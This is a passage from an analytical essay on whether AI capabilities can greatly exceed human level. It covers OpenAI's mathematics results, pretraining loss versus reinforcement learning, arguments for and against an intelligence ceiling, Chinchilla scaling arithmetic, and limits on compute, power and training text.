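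Something similar happened when OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten major open problems. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, both Sol and Claude Fable later proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Part of the obstacle had been that nobody had asked them. Heavy spending is an unlikely explanation for Astra's successes, because the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. (OpenAI also tried other major problems without success.)

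OpenAI's October 2026 release is harder to explain by better use of models. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that a single unreleased model produced 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, or about eleven for each family. It worked mostly from a single prompt and needed an average of three hours of compute per solution, so an elaborate harness or weeks of persistence can't explain its success.

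Outsiders can't confirm the conditions, however, because OpenAI released neither the prompts nor the compute time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The article quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who would consider it unverified that one agent solved these problems from one prompt until other people can use the model. *Slopocalypse*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, asks whether the model had access to mathematicians' private work. If it did, its data would explain part of its success.

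Running Sol on the same 4,000 problems, with the same prompts and three hours for each, would provide most of the missing control. If Sol solved nearly as many, that would mean the main change was that OpenAI posed problems on a larger scale. If it solved only a few, that would mean the new model is much better at mathematics, though the test wouldn't show whether the improvement came from pretraining or post-training.

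### How the rival explanations fare

According to Mint, Pachocki believes that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better compression. The record since February 2026 fits this view, but the flat stretch is harder to explain, because models won Olympiad medals and completed much longer coding tasks while prediction error hardly moved. Pachocki would attribute these gains to abilities that GPT-4 already had, others would attribute them to reinforcement learning, and the error scores can't show which explanation is right.

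Raschka takes a middle position, arguing that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. This fits both periods better than either of the stronger claims. It also implies that each stage limits what the others can achieve, so users can still benefit greatly in a year when pretraining improves slowly.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, says the gaps keeping models from greatly surpassing people in every field "are no longer intelligence" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). He thinks models now lack domain-specific know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 began solving the hardest problems on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Wang argues that models could already handle harder reasoning than most engineers or business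 professionals need at work, but still couldn't do those jobs because they lacked specialist knowledge, context and practical skill. He says progress on these weaknesses over the next two years made models good at coding, cybersecurity and longer tasks.

Wang then applies the same reasoning to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. On 21 November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved it with help from Claude, and other mathematicians are still checking the proof. Wang argues that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than proving the hypothesis, so models will be intelligent enough to automate AI research.

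The delay between o3's competition results and useful office assistants is good evidence that such assistants needed more than puzzle-solving ability. But base models and reasoning also improved during those two years, so the delay doesn't show that know-how and supporting software were all that was missing. Wang also assumes that a task people find easier than the Riemann hypothesis will be easier for a model, which is unsafe because models can be superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others. Choosing which experiment to run may take a kind of intelligence that proving theorems doesn't test.

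Sceptics such as the writer Ramez Naam and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus see no break in the trend. Epoch AI's index partly supports this view. If we measure Sol's gain over GPT-5 instead of GPT-5.2, the pace falls from 16 points a year to 12, which is close to the 11 points a year between o1 and GPT-5. Even at a steady pace, the cause of the gains could have changed, since better pretraining may have arrived just as the easiest gains from reinforcement learning ran out.

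Marcus raised a more basic objection to such trends in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). He argued that METR's chart rests on a flawed premise because it rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes. If he is right, the chart can't show whether progress is speeding up or steady.

### Mathematics, coding and office work

The answer depends partly on the kind of work. In competition mathematics, most of the improvement came before prediction error began to fall quickly, so reinforcement learning and longer reasoning account for most of it. In research mathematics, the largest jump came afterwards. Better pretraining is a likely cause, although no one has separated its effect from those of the other changes that came with it.

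Coding improved a great deal in both periods. On Ho and colleagues' fit, GPT-5's time horizon is about 48 times GPT-4's, and base models hardly changed between the two. Automated tests can check whether a program works, which makes coding well suited to reinforcement learning. Harnesses explain less of the progress, since switching between good harnesses changes recent models' scores by only a few points.

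Lower prediction error should also help most directly with coding, because OpenAI measures the error on code. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, the programmer geohot (2026) reports a result consistent with this. He gave several models the first week's assignment from a university course. GPT-6.2 Astra was the only one to pass every hidden test, and its program was a third as long as those from Kimi, Opus and GLM. A shorter program that works suggests better judgement more than greater persistence. But this was one person's test of one assignment, and the models came from different companies, so post-training could also explain the difference. In the spring of 2026 geohot had expected progress from current methods to level off, an expectation he now calls "dumb".

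Long office tasks provide the least evidence. Their results often can't be checked automatically, which makes reinforcement learning harder, and the information a model needs may be in someone's inbox or memory. Wang's explanation is most plausible for these tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest prediction error of any released model on OpenAI's chart, yet thezvi found it extremely poor at working out what users wanted. That is only one user's judgement, but it suggests that better prediction of code has not removed the main difficulty in office work.

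## Is there a ceiling on intelligence near the human level?

If there is a ceiling near the human level, better training and better harnesses can't take a model much beyond it. People were debating how far intelligence could exceed the best human minds long before today's models, and they often conflate three claims: that intelligence greater than any human's is possible, that a machine could exceed people by a wide margin, and that a wide margin would bring large practical advantages, such as faster science or more power over events. Someone could accept the first claim but think the best people are already close to the limit. Someone else could expect a wide margin but think it would matter little, because the world is too unpredictable or too slow to reward extra thinking.

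It is hard to state how far intelligence could exceed the human level, because "ten times as intelligent" has no meaning on a scale without a true zero. The same problem applies to the singularity hypothesis, examined by the philosopher David Thorstad, on which AI would become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The evidence about how far intelligence could go therefore comes mostly from comparing what different minds can do.

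### The limits of the human brain

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used physical comparisons like these to argue that machines have far more room to grow than brains do. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre can draw more than ten million times as much. Brain size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. A much larger brain would also have trouble working as a single unit, because nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 120 metres per second, or 60 centimetres in five milliseconds. Light in an optical fibre covers about 1,000 kilometres in the same time.

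The limits on human intelligence come from biology, since evolution had to make brains out of cells and run them on whatever food an animal could find. It would be a strange coincidence if human brains had reached the greatest intelligence that physics allows. This is a good reason to think greater intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show how much intelligence extra hardware would add.

Comparing animals gives a rough idea of whether intelligence has a ceiling near the human level. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen lists the number of neurons in a fly (250,000), a mouse (71 million), a cat (760 million) and a human (86 billion). A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, but nobody would call it 284 times as smart, so Branwen concludes that each extra neuron added less than the one before. Even so, the last increase produced a species that went to the moon. The number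 of neurons is clearly not all that matters, since elephants have three times as many as people but haven't matched human achievements, perhaps because they need so many to run their large bodies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more optimistic about the returns to larger brains. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), he points out that our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years. Large brains use a lot of energy, so he infers that extra brain tissue must have become more and more useful over that period, probably because the brain's "software" was improving too.

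### What differences between people show

People with similar brains can achieve very different things. The LessWrong post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* uses Albert Einstein as an example. In 1905, while working full time in a patent office, he proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity. His brain was not three times the size of other physicists' brains, and he had not studied for three times as many years. The post argues that near Einstein's level, a small increase in intelligence can greatly increase what someone can do.

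There is also a genetic reason to think the differences between human brains are small. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Yudkowsky therefore argues that complicated mental machinery has to be nearly universal in a species, so Einstein's brain must have been a minor variation on everyone else's. If variations that small can separate an average person from Einstein, larger changes in design might raise intelligence much further.

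Readers of the post raised two good objections. First, a physicist slightly ahead of everyone else can make discoveries that others would have made a few years later, so a famous career may reflect being ahead more than how far ahead. Second, evolution never selected people for abstract physics, which may be why a small change helped Einstein so much. Developers already train AI models for abstract reasoning, so they may have few easy improvements of that kind left. Differences between people are good evidence that the average person is not at a ceiling, but much weaker evidence about what is possible above Einstein's level.

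### Chess and Go

Games provide the clearest evidence of a wide margin, because they have a scale on which distances mean something. In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player in history, reached a peak of about 2882. Komodo, one of the best chess programs of 2016, had a rating of 3358. The formula for the program's expected share of the points is:

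expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) = 94%

Branwen calculates that a player who wins 94% of games wins 99.8% of five-game matches. (The figures are approximate, since programs get their ratings mostly by playing other programs.)

In Go, DeepMind's programs passed the best people and then kept improving. David Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated four versions on one scale:

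| Program | Elo rating | Notable result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | beat the European champion 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | beat leading professionals 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, which implies odds of about 4,000 to one that it would win a game between them. DeepMind made this improvement in less than two years. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself, and after three days of training a smaller version beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. The program evidently didn't need to copy human games to reach the human level, since it did better without them.

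Experts underestimated how much better computers could become at chess. The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites David Levy, an international chess master who predicted in 1996 that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. He then argued until at least 2017 that a person working with a computer could beat the best computer alone. According to the essay, this stopped being true around 2013, and the gap has widened since.

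Chess and Go are unusual because the rules never change, the winner is obvious and a program can practise without limit. They also have a ceiling, which is perfect play. Most adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no intelligence could do better than draw against them. In chess and Go, the best human players were far below the ceiling. People may therefore be near the limit in some kinds of work and far from it in others, and their own impression of how well they do is a poor guide to which.

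### Chollet's argument that intelligence depends on its situation

François Chollet set out the best-known case for a limit in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky's reply quotes it passage by passage. Chollet's argument has four premises:

- No method of solving problems is good at all of them, so every intelligence is specialised, and a human's is specialised in being human.
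- A mind needs a suitable body, upbringing and culture to develop. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.
- People with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over their circumstances, so the environment must be holding them back more than their brains are.
- Most human ability is in books, tools and institutions, so only a whole civilisation can build a mind better than a human's, and civilisation improves at a steady pace.

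The premise that every intelligence is specialised relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no method beats guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule estimates the chance of heads on the next flip as:

P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 151/227, or 67%. The rule works for a coin with any bias, without needing to know the bias in advance. It would be useless in a world where every sequence of flips was equally likely, because the chance of heads would still be 50% even after a thousand heads in a row. The no-free-lunch theorem gives such patternless worlds as much weight as our own. In a world with patterns, some methods work on more problems than others. A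 person is more general than the coin rule because they also notice when heads and tails alternate, and something could be more general than a person in the same way.

Yudkowsky answers the premise about people with very high IQs by arguing that even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but this would have been a bad reason to predict that humans never could. If brains within a species are all alike, we can learn little from the best of them about what a different design could do.

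He also accepts that every mind needs some experience, but not that it needs a lot. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human Go in three days. This example is weaker than it looks, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and play millions of games, while nobody has a perfect simulator of a living cell or an economy. In those fields a brilliant mind would still have to wait for experiments, which would limit its progress just as Amdahl's law limits the gain from thinking faster. Chollet's argument is therefore a good reason to expect practical results to arrive more slowly than raw intelligence would suggest, but not to expect a ceiling.

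### A ball that is already nearly round

Chollet has since made a different argument, which the blogger Alex Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning, which can't rise above 100%, so he calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares making a mind smarter to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters after a certain point. He thinks people are already close to that point, and that they can get a machine's other advantages, such as perfect memory, from tools.

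The game of twenty questions shows how such a bound works. If someone is thinking of one of a million equally likely objects, each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities. Even a perfect player needs about 20 questions on average, because log₂(1,000,000) is 19.9. A good human player who needs 25 is close to the limit, and more intelligence could save at most about five questions.

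Nobody has calculated the corresponding limit for science, so the claim that people are close to it is a guess. Towell mainly objects that a notebook can store 500 facts but can't help a person consider how they all interact at once. People can hold only about seven items in mind. The shape of a protein depends on interactions among hundreds or thousands of parts, and for decades scientists couldn't predict it well, even with computers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* puts the accuracy of predictions at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold and about 90% after it.

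AlphaFold is not a counterexample to Chollet's claim as he defines intelligence, because it learned inefficiently, from more than 100,000 known protein structures. But it shows that a system can far exceed people without learning efficiently. A ceiling on Chollet's ratio would not limit what a machine can do, since a machine can make up for inefficient learning with far more experience than a person could have in a lifetime.

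### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argued in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *David Deutsch* that no machine could understand anything that people are inherently unable to understand. In his view, the brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program given enough time and memory, and people can add speed and memory with the same technology machines use. If some idea required special brain hardware, that hardware could only be another computer, so an artificial part could do the same job. He concludes that the only remaining differences between minds are in software, which people can learn.

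Patel objected that people don't seem universal. About a fifth of American adults were in the lowest group in a national literacy survey, unable to do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch replied that, except for people with brain damage, this depends on what they have learned and wanted to learn. Patel also pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, and that skull size and IQ correlate at about 0.3. Deutsch thinks some unknown feature of how adults treat the twins could explain their scores. This is possible, but his theory is difficult to test if he can always attribute contrary evidence to an unknown cause.

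Even if Deutsch is right, his conclusion doesn't rule out AI outperforming people by a very wide margin. A person with a pencil could in principle work through every calculation in a language model. But a model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion calculations for each token, so someone doing one per second, day and night, would need about 6,300 years per token. Branwen imagines an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks that eventually understands human civilisation, and remarks that the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that a truly universal computer needs infinite memory, which people don't have, so their quantitative limits become qualitative ones.

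Deutsch accepts that speed and memory limit what people can do in practice. He rejects only the claim that some ideas would remain beyond people however much hardware they added. Those who worry about far more capable machines are mostly concerned with what would happen before people had upgraded themselves.

### Problems that are hard for any computer

Some problems become harder so quickly as they grow that extra intelligence may seem almost useless. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. If each extra city doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more cities, because 2^10 is 1,024.

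Branwen reconstructs an argument against powerful AI from this fact, and attributes one version of it to Ramez Naam. According to the argument, most tasks that require intelligence are hard in this way, so even a much better machine could solve only slightly larger problems. Solving those would bring only slightly larger rewards, which would have small consequences in the long run, so AI will not change much. The conclusion follows from the premises, but Branwen thinks nearly all of them are doubtful or false.

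The theorems concern methods that always find the perfect answer, which practical work seldom requires. Programs have found the exact shortest route for a problem with 85,900 cities, and a route within 0.05% of the shortest for a map of 1,904,711 cities around the world. People can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. No intelligence could find a modern encryption key by trying every possibility, but spies regularly read encrypted messages by stealing the key or tapping the computer before it encrypts them.

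Small improvements can bring large rewards wherever there is competition. A sprinter who is 1% faster wins the race, and an investor who beats the market by 1% a year can make a fortune. Komodo would have won nearly every chess match against Carlsen by choosing slightly better moves. Small advantages can also build up over time, so a company that grows a little faster each year may eventually dominate its market.

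Some experts think Branwen dismisses complexity too easily. Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that intelligence has no technical definition and that the theory of hard problems is a better guide to what AI can do. A complexity theorist who posts as lazygraduatestudent agrees with many of Branwen's objections but says many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. He suggests AI may never predict chaotic systems really well, though he doesn't think this makes AI safe.

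### Chaos

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors of measurement grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose they double every two days. If better instruments make the first error k times smaller, they extend the forecast by:

extra days = 2 × log₂(k)

If errors double every two days, measuring the weather a thousand times as accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. A millionfold improvement would add about 40 days. To add a year, the measurements would have to be about 10^55 times as accurate, which no instrument could achieve. The real atmosphere is probably even less predictable, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones.

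Extra intelligence helps little in forecasting a chaotic system, because the forecaster mainly lacks data. This ceiling would apply to any mind with the same instruments. But it covers only problems that depend on the details of such a system, so it doesn't apply to proving a theorem or writing a program.

People can also control some things they can't predict. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a fingertip will fall a minute from now, but a person can keep it upright with constant small corrections. Branwen quotes Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann, who hoped to predict every stable process and control every unstable one. Intelligence may therefore be more useful for steering a chaotic system than for forecasting it, if the system responds to small pushes.

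### The test of forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in many fields most of the error is "irreducible" because events are partly random, and that people are already close to the best possible performance. Chess is an exception, they accept, because speed is a major human limitation there and machines far outperform people. They propose testing their claim in two fields. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

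A common way to score a forecast shows what irreducible error means. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says f, the average score is:

average score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Forecasting error that seems irreducible can be partly ignorance, and the forecasters making it may have no way to know. For events that seem to have a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 80% has an average squared error of 0.22, and one who says 70% has an error of 0.21, so nearly all of the error seems irreducible. But if a better-informed forecaster can tell that half of these events have a 95% chance and the other half only 45%, that forecaster's error is 0.15. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar objection, that we can't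 tell how random the world is from our own limited understanding of it.

Some evidence suggests that people are close to the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, of forecasts about sports results and cinema takings. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, did only 3–6% better than simple statistical models. Either both were near the limit, or both lacked information that would have made a difference.

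AI forecasters have improved quickly since then. In July 2023 they were slightly worse than ordinary people and much worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding records of accurate prediction. Dan Gardner, who co-wrote *Superforecasting*, reports in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* that this wide gap did not last. An AI system has also won a Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people, although luck strongly affects who wins a single tournament. The boldest claims come from company founders. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports one founder's claim that his system was beating the stock market by 25%, and prediction markets by similar margins. The post treats such accounts as credible, but founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it. The evidence so far suggests that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters, which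 Narayanan and Kapoor's view allows, but it doesn't yet show that AI is far better than they are.

The results on persuasion are harder to reconcile with their view. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) compared AI with people who persuade others for a living or in competitions. The study included four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 462*). The AI systems changed people's minds about policy more than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money. The AI was ahead even when the experts chose their own issues and researched them in advance, according to Against Moloch's *AI Radar #31*.

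If debate champions had been near the limit of persuasion, AI could not have reliably outdone them. But the conversations took place in text, where a fundraiser can't use a friendly face or tone of voice. Clark also notes that people could match the AI when the researchers put artificial constraints on it, so at least part of its advantage depends on the conditions. The study also didn't test exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Giving to charity costs the donor money, but many donors are glad to have given, which is different from being talked into something harmful.

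Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have replied to these results, but their essay contains a possible answer. They say that AI is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people who have AI to help them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by definition, because any improvement in AI also improves the person using it. Chess suggests a way to test the claim. Researchers could give debate champions the same AI as an assistant and see whether they persuade more people than the AI does alone. If the champions add nothing, as has happened with chess players, then comparing AI with people who have its help would amount to comparing the AI with itself.

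## Could present training methods produce a far more capable model?

Even if there is no ceiling on capability near the human level, developers still need a method that can take models beyond that level. They currently pretrain larger models on more data, look for cheaper ways to do so, and then train the models further with reinforcement learning. How capable this can make models depends on how much more computation, data and research developers can put in, and on how much those additions improve the models.

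### A formula for prediction error

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives a formula, now usually called the Chinchilla scaling law, for the final log-perplexity, or loss, of such a model:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A/N^α is the part of the loss that remains because a model of limited size can't store every useful pattern, and B/D^β is the part that remains because the model has trained on a limited amount of text. E is the loss that even an unlimited model with unlimited data would have. The researchers estimated all five constants from their results.

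The model they trained to test their conclusions, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. It is far behind today's models, but the constants are public, so it still makes a good example:

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.3392 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.2849 = 1.6934 + 0.0852 + 0.1423 = 1.9209

The constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the results from a published chart by reading the colour of each dot, and fitted the formula again. The new fit gave a higher floor, 1.8172, with a standard error of 0.03. One of the original researchers then confirmed that the original team's fitting program had stopped too early. The table gives both versions' predictions as the model and its data each grow in tenfold steps.

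| Parameters | Tokens | Compute relative to Chinchilla | Loss, original constants | Loss, re-estimated constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.806 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.750 | 1.848 |
| unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 |

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of data takes roughly 6ND calculations, so increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times as much computation. With the original constants, the first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.115 and the next by only 0.057. The gains shrink because each increase removes about half of the remaining avoidable error.

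The lower rows of the table are illustrations rather than forecasts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further a model is from those used to fit it. The floor also depends on the text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a fit to a different collection of web pages gives a floor of about 1.87. OpenAI's scores on its own code are below 1, far under any of these floors, because code is more predictable than prose and the tokenisers differ. Chinchilla's constants therefore don't determine the floor for OpenAI's test.

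### Small falls in loss, large gains in ability

The formula predicts loss, and a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability. Suppose a model has to get 100 tokens in a row right to complete a calculation. Its chance of success is e^(−100 × s), where s is its average loss on those tokens, in nats. At 98% accuracy per token, s is 0.020 and the model completes 13% of the calculations. At 99%, s falls to 0.010 and it completes 37%, nearly three times as many.

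For example, DeepMind compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model that had four times as many parameters but was trained on much less text with about the same compute. On a set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 7.75 for Gopher to 7.16 for Chinchilla, a drop of 0.08 in log-perplexity. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 67.6%, so Chinchilla gave about a fifth fewer wrong answers. But it did worse than Gopher in formal logic and university mathematics. Better prediction raised average accuracy without improving every kind of reasoning, and it helped least in mathematics, where OpenAI's models have since improved most.

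### Computation, chips and power

The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, or roughly fivefold a year, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Part of this growth came from conditions that can't recur. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. Developers also had a vast amount of digital text to train on. More of the growth now has to come from new factories and power stations, which take years to build.

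New chips also take time to install. Vladimir Nesov, writing on the forum LessWrong, expects most of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems, announced for 2027, to be installed in 2029. How much computing power a developer has in 2028 therefore depends largely on orders it has already placed.

Electricity may be the hardest limit. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. If its computation grew fivefold every year for four years, it would need about 160 gigawatts, a third of the average electricity consumption of the United States. That assumes the energy efficiency of leading chips keeps improving by about 40% a year, as Epoch AI estimates. In 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Starting from one gigawatt in 2026, that would allow training compute to grow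 two- to threefold a year. Developers can still scale up at that pace, but they would need better methods to make up for the shortfall from fivefold growth.

### Why estimates of efficiency range from 3 to 60

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods let a developer reach the same result with less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given prediction error had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. In late 2025, Aaron Scher argued on LessWrong that the compute needed to match an existing model's capability might be falling about 60-fold a year.

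Ho's estimate concerns prediction error, while Scher's concerns catching up with a capability that some model already has. A developer who is catching up can train on a stronger model's answers, copy others' methods, and use post-training to raise benchmark scores. None of that works as well at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to learn from. A 60-fold annual gain would let models trained with little compute catch up very quickly, but it wouldn't mean that the best models improve as though their developers had 60 times the compute.

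The choice of comparison matters just as much, because a badly designed older model makes its successor look like a bigger advance than it is. According to an internal Meta memo reported by The Decoder, the company's new model, Avocado, is ten times as efficient as its Maverick model and a hundred times as efficient as its Behemoth model.

Gains from better training methods also depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many improvements on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and could account for only a small part of the estimated progress since 2012. Most of the rest came from switching to transformers, whose advantage over the previous design grows with compute. This may be why Patel and Han's small-scale experiments gave modest results. If the gains they found from data and methods multiply, the total is about 44-fold from 2019 to 2025, or slightly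 less than twofold a year.

Several companies claim that large gains are still available. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the start-up matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $500,000. The start-up then used ten times as much compute and did better than every public base model in its tests of prediction error. If independent researchers confirm this, developers of leading open models have been missing much cheaper methods. But these are a company's claims about its own model, and the largest developers may already use similar methods.

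Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* (2026) describes a technique in which the model reads and predicts small groups of neighbouring tokens together for the first 20–40% of training, then switches to ordinary prediction. Nous Research reports that training takes between a third and a half of the usual time. In its example, the faster run reached the same loss as the ordinary one but used 2 trillion tokens instead of 1.05 trillion. The method saves compute by using more data, so it would be less attractive to a developer short of text.

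### How much text is left

In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, though it could be a third of that or three times as much. The Chinchilla researchers found that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, using about 47,000 times Chinchilla's compute.

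Developers often train on many more than 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio minimises only the cost of training. A smaller model trained on more data can be just as good and is cheaper to run, which matters to a company that serves millions of users. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same supply of text would run out at a tenth of the compute.

Developers can delay a shortage of new text by repeating the text they have. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports that training on the same data up to four times is almost as good as using new data. Developers can also have models write new text, which works best where a program can check it. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop progress in the next couple of years. However, expert writing on hard subjects is much scarcer than text in general, and the Chinchilla formula doesn't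 account for this because it treats every token as equally useful.

### Tasks with answers a computer can check

Reinforcement learning needs tasks rather than text, and developers can generate almost unlimited programming exercises with automated tests. For work that a computer can't mark, they can use human feedback, but this doesn't scale as well, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights*.

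The model also learns less per hour of computation from longer tasks. Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that a pass or fail mark carries at most one bit of information, even if the model wrote many thousands of tokens to get it. In pretraining, the model gets a correction on every token. A model that succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts may need a thousand long attempts to produce one success to learn from.

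Better pretraining gives reinforcement learning more successes to learn from. If a new base model raises the success rate on a hard task from one in a thousand to one in ten, reinforcement learning has a hundred times as many. A fall in pretraining loss could therefore improve the finished model much more than the base model's performance would suggest. That would fit the record since early 2026, though nobody has published an experiment that isolates the effect.

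### Pachocki's forecast

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. In the passage thezvi quotes, he says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. The forecast is plausible, since earlier falls in log-perplexity came with new abilities. But unless someone specifies the expected abilities in advance, almost any impressive result could count as a success.

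OpenAI would start from the model that began solving open mathematics problems, which has a loss of about 0.76. If loss keeps falling at the rate Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, reaching the new range would take about five to six months. At the earlier rate, it would take about three years.

How difficult this is depends heavily on the unknown floor. The table assumes that a hundredfold increase in effective compute (computation multiplied by efficiency) halves the avoidable error, as the original Chinchilla constants imply. The real rate for OpenAI's code may differ.

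| If the floor is | Effective compute needed to go from 0.76 to 0.69 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.9 times as much |
| 0.30 | 3 times as much |
| 0.50 | 8 times as much |
| 0.65 | 830 times as much |

If computation and efficiency each grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. OpenAI would then cross the gap in about a year if the floor is 0.50, which is easily within reach of present methods. If the floor is 0.65, crossing it would take about three years of heavy investment, and the company's loss curve would flatten along the way.

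### Models that design their successors

Pachocki also predicts that "as soon as 2027" there could be an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, with AI finding many of them. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, describes a feedback loop in which clever ideas lower a model's loss, and models with lower loss are better at coming up with clever ideas.

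Pachocki's reasons are that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and that mathematics has just been through a sudden change of this kind. But mathematics is an imperfect guide, because a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, while an idea for pretraining may work on a small model and fail on a large one. The only sure way to test such an idea is to train the large model, which can use a substantial share of a company's computing capacity.

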